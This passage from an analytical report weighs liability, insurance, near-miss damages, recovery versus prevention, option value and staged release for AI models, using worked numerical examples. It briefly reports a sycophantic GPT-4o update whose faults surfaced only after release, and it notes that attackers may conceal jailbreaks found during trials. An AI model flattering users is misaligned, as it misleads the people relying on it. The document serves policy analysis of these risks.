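Liability therefore makes the firm account for only a hundredth of the expected harm. A safety measure that costs $500 million and halves the risk would save the public an expected $5 billion a year but save the firm only $50 million, so a firm that considers only its own costs will not buy it.

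The effect on recovery is worse. If the firm could prepare an emergency response that would cut the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion, the public would gain an expected $9 billion, but the firm would gain nothing, because either sum would bankrupt it. Liability gives this firm no reason to pay for a repair plan unless the plan can bring the damage below $10 billion.

Leading AI developers are worth many times $10 billion, which narrows the gap. A firm worth $500 billion would take half of the expected harm into account. But much of that value rests on investors' hopes for future profits and would probably vanish after a catastrophe, when the victims needed the money. Liability isn't executives' only reason for caution, however, since they also care about their reputations and don't want to die in a pandemic themselves.

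Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it makes a claim easier to win without adding to the funds available to pay it. Institute for Law & AI commentary defends strict liability against the usual complaint that it would hold back innovation, on the grounds that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply is fair but incomplete. A developer who pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, because users and competitors get the rest, may abandon some projects worthwhile for the public.

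One weakness of regulation is that officials may not know what to require. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, such as tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. An approval scheme built on bad tests could delay harmless models and pass dangerous ones.

### Insurance, bonds and damages for near misses

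Lawmakers could instead try to make liability work for firms that can't pay, for example by requiring insurance. The firm then pays for the risk every year, and the insurer has a reason to check the firm's precautions because it would lose money in an accident. For the firm in the example, a premium that reflected the whole risk would be at least $10 billion a year, which is everything the firm is worth. That may be the right result, since the owners would then not find the business worth running until they made it safer.

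But no insurer could honour the policy. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024, which must also cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The usual precedent is US nuclear power, where each reactor operator must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. That pool would cover 1.6% of a trillion-dollar loss.

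Insurers also set prices using past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are sceptical of relying on either for AI safety. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as exposed customer records, where insurers can compare firms and charge the careless ones more.

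Another possibility is a bond, money that a firm sets aside before it starts. American coal-mining companies have to post one to guarantee that they will restore the land, and they get the money back once they have. A bond stops a firm from paying out its profits to shareholders and then going bankrupt when the claims arrive. But a firm worth $10 billion can't post a bond of $1 trillion, and a bond large enough to matter would keep smaller developers out of the market.

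In the most ambitious proposal, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for near misses. If a model caused a small harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for both the harm and the catastrophe it risked, before an actual catastrophe could leave it unable to pay.

The proposal works best for dangers that produce frequent near misses. In the example, ordinary liability leaves $9.9 billion of the expected harm uncounted each year. If the firm expects ten near misses a year, damages of $990 million for each would cover that amount. If it expects one every five years, the damages for each would have to be $49.5 billion, which the firm couldn't pay.

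It also faces legal obstacles. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the actual harm will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $5 million of damage, that suggests a limit of about $45 million, far below $990 million. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe are outside it. A legislature might avoid some of these limits by setting the penalty itself, but someone would still have to estimate how close the catastrophe came to happening, and experts would disagree by a factor of ten or more.

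Like a strict recall policy, a huge penalty for each near miss would discourage developers from looking for problems or reporting them. The Institute for Law & AI, in its work on the EU rules, considers the opposite approach of protecting firms from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do. Regulators can combine the two approaches by making the penalty for a near miss much higher when the developer hid it.

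### Does easy recovery make firms careless?

Liability can also fail when each error is small and the developer can clean up easily. If removing a leaked conversation takes one click, the developer has less reason to prevent the next leak. This matters only if the click solves the developer's problem without restoring the victim to their position before the leak.

Suppose that a chatbot exposes the private information of 10,000 people a year, and that a check costing $2 million a year would prevent all of these errors. Without the check, the developer spends $50 on removing each disclosure, or $500,000 in total, so it saves money by skipping the check. But each victim still loses an average of $600 after the removal, because somebody has already read the information. The full cost of the errors is

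10,000 × ($50 + $600) = $6.5 million,

more than three times the cost of preventing them.

A duty of reasonable care corrects this by counting the victims' losses too. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave the duty a formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

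*B* < *P* × *L*.

When repair is possible, *L* should be the cost of the repair plus any remaining loss. The developer in the example is negligent because the check costs $2 million, less than the $6.5 million cost of the errors. If removal left the victims no worse off, the errors would cost only $500,000, and skipping the check would be reasonable. Under the formula, a developer gets credit for recovery only to the extent that it works. Rule 502(b) is stricter in one respect, because a quick clawback doesn't excuse a party's carelessness before the release.

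Reasonable care can include preparing to repair errors as well as preventing them. A developer that kept no earlier version of its model, or never tested its shutdown procedure, might be negligent even if nobody could have prevented the original error.

The duty can also influence firms that are too poor to pay in full. Suppose the $10 billion firm could halve its 1% risk with an $80 million precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $50 million, so the firm would not buy it. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing if an accident still happens. The precaution would then save the whole $100 million, so the firm would buy it. However, victims of the remaining risk would get no compensation. The firm would not buy the $500 million measure under either rule, so a regulator would have to require it.

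A court can apply the formula only if it can find out what the developer knew and what the precautions would have cost. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the current secrecy around AI development leaves everyone worse off. It considers models from other industries, including aviation's outside checks and nuclear rules against the "strategic overlooking" of risks. Good records would also protect careful developers, who could use them to show a judge what they had done.

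Few people will hire a lawyer over a $600 loss, so the developer in the example would face its full $6 million bill only if the victims could sue as a group or a regulator could fine it on their behalf. Otherwise the duty of care would go largely unenforced, and the developer would still compare the $2 million cost of the check with the $500,000 cost of the clean-up.

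## When can recovery take the place of prevention?

The developer in the previous section saved money by skipping a check that would have cost $2 million, because removing leaked information cost it only $500,000 a year. But its victims still lost $600 each after the removal. A sound comparison of prevention and recovery has to include the harm that remains after a repair as well as the cost of the repair.

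### Weighing prevention against repair

An institution's total expected cost is

*c* + *p*(*c*) × [(1 − *r*)*H* + *R*].

The institution spends *c* on prevention, and *p*(*c*) is the chance that an error happens anyway, which falls as *c* rises. *H* is the harm the error would do if nobody responded, *r* is the share of that harm that recovery removes, and *R* is the cost of recovery. The square brackets contain the total loss from one error, including the cost of recovery. For an institution that makes many errors, *p*(*c*) can stand for the expected number of them.

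*H* has to include harm to other people. A firm that can't pay for such harm will use a smaller value for *H* and spend too little on prevention, a problem Shavell identified.

Another dollar of prevention lowers the chance of an error by −*p*′(*c*), where *p*′(*c*) is the rate at which the chance changes with spending. The dollar is worth spending as long as

−*p*′(*c*) × [(1 − *r*)*H* + *R*] > 1.

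Better recovery makes the amount in brackets smaller, so prevention stops paying for itself sooner.

As an invented example, suppose an error would do $10 million of harm and recovery costs $100,000. Without prevention the chance of an error is 40%, and every $100,000 spent on prevention halves it. If recovery removes 90% of the harm, an error costs $1.1 million, including the cost of recovery. The first $100,000 of prevention saves an expected $220,000, the second saves $110,000, and the third would save only $55,000. The institution should stop after spending $200,000, when the chance of an error is 10%.

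If recovery removes only 10% of the harm, an error costs $9.1 million, and the institution should spend $500,000 on prevention, which lowers the chance of an error to 1.25%. With good recovery, it can spend $300,000 less and accept a chance of error eight times as high. It should still spend something on prevention unless recovery removes more than 96% of the harm.

Recovery also requires spending in advance, on measures such as logs, saved versions and practice drills. Preparation that raises *r* from 80% to 90% saves *p* × 0.1 × *H*, which is $100,000 when the chance of error is 10% but only $12,500 when it is 1.25%. An institution that overestimates how well its prevention works will therefore also spend too little on preparing for recovery.

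### How delay weakens recovery

The value of *r* depends on how soon somebody notices the error and how far the copies have spread. As a simple model, suppose that half of the remaining harm occurs every *h* hours, that the institution notices after *t* hours, and that it can then stop a share *q* of the harm still to come. This gives

*r* = *q* × (½)^(*t*/*h*).

Take the same $10 million of harm, with *h* at six hours and *q* at 80%.

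| Time until someone notices | Share of harm that recovery removes | Cost of the error, including repair |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 80% | $2.1 million |
| 6 hours | 40% | $6.1 million |
| 24 hours | 5% | $9.6 million |

In practice, *q* usually falls too, because recipients pass copies to people the institution can't identify. Recovery therefore weakens faster than the table shows. An alarm can be worth as much as a better filter. At a 10% chance of error, detecting the error immediately instead of after six hours reduces the expected loss by $400,000.

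Delay matters less when recovery works by barring the use of information, as when a judge excludes a privileged memo.

### The value of waiting

Someone considering a release can often delay the decision, and economists have worked out the value of delaying when the decision can't be reversed later. The idea dates from two 1974 papers on environmental damage, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

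Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which is permanent, or preserve it and decide again later. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits in each period, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. Developing now is worth

*B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1)],

where E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. If the planner waits and learns the future benefits before choosing, the land is worth

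*B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0), *B*₂(1)}].

A planner who ignores the chance to learn would replace the last term with max{E[*B*₂(0)], E[*B*₂(1)]}, choosing one use based on averages. This value is never larger than the original term, because choosing after learning the facts is at least as good as choosing before. Economists call the difference option value, or quasi-option value. Henry proved that planners who work with averages, as Fisher says he has, make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

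The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose, for illustration, that a release brings a benefit of 10 and carries a 5% chance of a loss of 500, in units such as millions of dollars.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release, when withdrawal would avoid 90% of the loss | 10 − 0.05 × 50 | 7.5 |
| Release, when nobody can withdraw it | 10 − 0.05 × 500 | −15 |
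| Never release | | 0 |
| Wait to learn whether it is safe, and release only if it is | 0.95 × 10 | 9.5 |

The model is worth releasing in the first case but not in the second, although the chance of a loss is the same in both. The release breaks even when withdrawal would avoid 60% of the loss.

Waiting looks best here only because the table leaves out the loss from delay. If the developer could withdraw the model after release, it should wait only if that loss is less than 2, the difference between 9.5 and 7.5. If it couldn't, it should wait if the loss is less than 9.5, because the alternative is never to release. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the same rule for business investment: a firm should start an irreversible project only when deferring it would cost more than waiting is worth.

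The table also assumes that waiting reveals for certain whether a model is dangerous. Suppose instead that the developer waits for a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and never rejects a safe one. Waiting is then worth 7.05 when nobody can withdraw the release. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, releasing every model that passes is worth −2.75, so the developer would do better not to release. The test has to catch about 61% of dangerous models before an irreversible release is better than not releasing.

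### Can anyone learn without releasing?

According to the OECD, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Two economic models of AI adoption differ mainly on whether a delay provides that chance.

In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, society learns about the danger as time passes, however little it uses the technology. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ, so every quiet year makes one less likely. The probability μ that the technology is dangerous falls according to

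dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Suppose that μ, the probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster, starts at 10%, and that a disaster would take five years to arrive on average. After five years without one, μ is about 4%. Some sectors would be unable to stop using the technology after a disaster, so it is best to adopt it slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in the technology can justify slower adoption, because they assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay gives up little of a very large long-run benefit.

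*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that the harm can be discovered only through use, so nothing is learned by delaying. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. Next period's results count 90% as much as this period's. With a 30% chance of harm, adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the planner can stop if it is. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63 on average, which brings the expected total to 0.43.

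With benefit *b*, damage *d* and discount factor δ (0.9 in the example), reversible adoption pays if the chance of harm is below

(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*),

or about 39% here. (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoff formula gives a plus.) When adoption is irreversible, full adoption from the start is best only if the chance of harm is below *b* / [(1 + δ)*d* − δ*b*], or about 15%. At 20%, the best course is to begin with roughly two-thirds of full adoption.

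Both assumptions hold for some disclosures. A laboratory can ask a model for a dangerous method before release, so a delay for testing can reveal whether the model would provide it. But the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's tests, and its faults became clear only after release. A general pause would probably not have revealed them unless somebody had used the time to build a test for sycophancy.

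*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

### Resilience or precaution?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies put too much effort into prevention. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, contrasts anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means preventing harm in advance, and it works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely that is, and what would stop it without making things worse. Resilience means learning from harm and recovering from it. It requires less foresight, but it depends on resources that people can apply to any problem, such as wealth, knowledge and good organisation.

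Wildavsky also argued that prevention itself harms some people. A ban on a new drug, for example, protects people from its side effects but leaves others without treatment. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's 1988 book, quotes the principle that "'Net benefit,' not 'no harm,' should be the criterion of choice". The book described much regulation as "trial without error", an attempt to gain the benefits of experiment while forbidding mistakes. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" is that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail.

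The clawback system fits this description fairly well, since one general procedure for returning documents handles errors that no lawyer could have predicted.

The rule of sacrifice assumes, however, that the whole survives when a part fails. One company's bad chatbot update meets that condition, but a published pathogen method may not, because it endangers many people who had nothing to do with the company. Wildavsky accepted part of this point. According to the publisher's summary of his *Searching for Safety*, society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and Short reports that Wildavsky prefers anticipation when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society and pays little attention to who suffers the harms. If a hospital leaks a patient's records, for example, the improvements it makes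 afterwards do little for that patient.

The law professor Cass Sunstein gives more weight to harms that nobody can repair. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle under which people pay a premium to keep things as they are, which preserves their options while they gather information. Sunstein has defended a similar precaution against catastrophes. In the release example, the premium is the loss from delay, which is worth accepting up to 9.5 if nobody can withdraw the model and up to 2 if the developer can.

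Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, if a remedy exists but isn't enough, or perhaps if outsiders can never know whether the remedy is enough. All three occur after a disclosure. Nobody can make a competitor forget a secret process, compensation doesn't restore a patient's privacy, and a company that pays a thief to delete files can't tell whether any copies remain.

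One objection is that every choice is irreversible in some way. Sunstein (2010) grants in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time moves only forward. If a model would help doctors diagnose patients, some patients who die during a one-year delay might have lived, and releasing the model later won't help them. A rule against all irreversible choices would therefore forbid both releasing the model and holding it back.

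It is more useful to compare how much harm people could still prevent after changing their minds. A developer that regrets a delay can still release the model, and the losses from waiting then mostly stop growing. A developer that regrets publishing weights can't prevent further harm from their use. This difference is usually a reason to wait, but not always. A tool for finding software flaws may be of little use to defenders if attackers get a similar one first, so delaying its release can also be a mistake that nobody can correct.

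### Applying the test

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured *r* for most of these cases.

| Error | How much harm recovery removes | Can recovery replace some prevention? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged document disclosed in a lawsuit | Most, if a court order preserves the privilege | Yes | The document contains someone else's secrets, or is damaging outside court |
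| Password sent to a stranger | Nearly all, if the owner changes it before anyone uses it | Yes | How soon the owner finds out |
| Leaked medical records | Little. Patients can fight fraud but not regain privacy | No | Whether anyone opened the file |
| Bad update to a hosted model | Most future harm, but little of what has already happened | Yes, for mild faults that the developer would notice quickly | Whether the model can act on other systems |
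| Disclosure of an unpatched software flaw | Some, depending on how fast owners install a fix | Only partly. Secrecy still matters until the fix is ready | How soon attackers have a working method |
| Leaked or published weights of a frontier (leading) model | Almost none once strangers have copies | No, if the model is dangerous | How much it adds to what people can already get |
| Disclosure of a method for making a pathogen | Almost none without a ready vaccine or other defence | No | Whether the people who get it could carry it out |

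Even when the answer is yes, the institution should keep checking for errors. In the million-document lawsuit, a first review missed 1,000 privileged documents. If a second review would cost $500,000 and catch 800 of them, it is worth the money only if an average disclosure would still cost more than $625 after a clawback. Disclosing an email about a lunch meeting costs far less, while disclosing a memo about the company's weakest argument may cost far more. The company should therefore probably reread only the files of the people who discussed strategy and rely on clawback for the rest.

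For the software flaw, recovery can replace prevention if most owners install the patch before attackers build an exploit, which nobody can predict well. If attackers need three weeks, most owners may have installed the patch by then, and recovery works rather well. If AI gives attackers an exploit on the first day, keeping the flaw secret until the patch is ready becomes much more valuable.

Frontier weights are the hardest case because several estimates are uncertain. If nobody can withdraw the release in the earlier example, it is worth −15. Someone who thinks the chance of the loss is 0.5% instead of 5% would value the release at 7.5. So would someone who accepts the 5% but thinks attackers could do 90% of the damage with other tools, which leaves an added loss of only 50. Both could favour publishing the weights while agreeing that nobody can recall them. At a loss of 500, the release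 breaks even when the chance is 2%, and no current test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% one.

*Responsibility follows control* accepts that releasing a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment anyone has meaningful control over it, but would still allow publication by default. It would assign duties to everyone who controls a later step, such as the company that decides which tools a model can use and whether a person must approve its actions. These duties raise *r* for mistakes inside a well-run product. They don't help against people who download the weights to misuse them, because those people control all the later steps themselves. Publication by default is therefore easier to defend for models whose likely harms are accidents than for models that could help someone make a weapon.

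### Staged release

A developer can often learn from a small release before it commits to a large one. Suppose the developer in the example first offers its model to a tenth of its users, which brings a tenth of the benefit and risks a tenth of the loss. If the trial always reveals a danger, the plan is worth

1 − 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 9 = 7.05,

even if nobody can undo the harm done during the trial. Releasing to everyone at once was worth −15. The trial has much the same effect as a withdrawal that avoids 90% of the loss, because most users never meet the dangerous model.

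A smaller trial risks less, but like a small test, it is more likely to miss a rare fault. If the trial in the example fails to detect a dangerous model more than about 32% of the time, the whole plan has a negative expected value.

Trials are weakest at revealing deliberate misuse. An attacker who finds a jailbreak during the trial has good reason to keep it secret until the full release. The first users may also be unusually well behaved, particularly if the developer chose them. A trial without incidents is therefore better evidence that a model won't accidentally harm ordinary users than that criminals can't exploit it, so the developer needs to pay people to attack the model during the trial.

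In *The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary in the Oman Observer newspaper, Gans calls the choice between AI and no AI a false dilemma and recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. Gans (2024) also proposes changing institutions and infrastructure to make it easier to stop using AI. For example, a hospital that keeps its old booking system running for a year can drop a faulty AI scheduler in a day. Keeping the old system costs money every month, but it gives the hospital a higher *r*.

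A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should make that the last stage of release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, because publishing them ends most of the developer's options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that frontier developers keep control of access to their models.

Staging also helps little when one recipient can pass everything on. If a developer gives a dangerous biological method to 1% of its users and one of them posts it online, the trial does most of the damage that a full release would. The formula for the trial works only if a tenth of the users means a tenth of the loss, which isn't true for any information that people can copy and that stays harmful.

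### When expected values mislead

Expected value is a poor guide when the worst outcome has no clear limit. Suppose an error has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100, a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, a 0.01% chance of causing a loss of 10,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as the analyst counts more of them. The result depends on how many of the rarest and largest losses the analyst includes, and those are the losses with the least evidence.

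In reality the harm has a limit, since the worst case is the death of everyone. But putting a number on that harm is controversial, and the choice of number can decide the result. Acemoglu and Lensman point to a 2023 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. In that model, whether AI is worth using depends heavily on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much they can benefit from extra consumption.

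Expected values also mislead when a loss would end the chance to learn. Wildavsky's trial and error requires that someone remain to learn from the error, and a planner in Gans's model can stop after the first period only if still able to act. Suppose that each release in a series brings a benefit of 10 and has a 5% chance of ending the series for good. The chance of getting through 20 releases is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. On average, the series lasts 20 releases and brings a total benefit of 200. Cutting the risk to 1% raises these averages to 100 releases and 1,000, if later benefits count as much as earlier ones. An analyst who judged each release separately, leaving out the benefits of later ones, would greatly underestimate the value of the extra safety.

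For losses of this kind, an institution can first set a limit on the chance of ruin, then use the cost formula only to choose among plans that stay below it. A limit of zero would rule out every plan, including delay, because a world without the new technology also faces pandemics and wars. Any other limit is partly arbitrary. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long used a limit of one extra death per million people over a lifetime of exposure. Wildavsky and Wildavsky trace that figure to another agency's attempt to find a number essentially equal to zero, and note that an average person has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any hour.

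A limit on the risk of ruin also has to cover the whole series of decisions. If regulators allowed every release a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, each one might look acceptable, but 100 releases would together carry a chance of about 9.5%.
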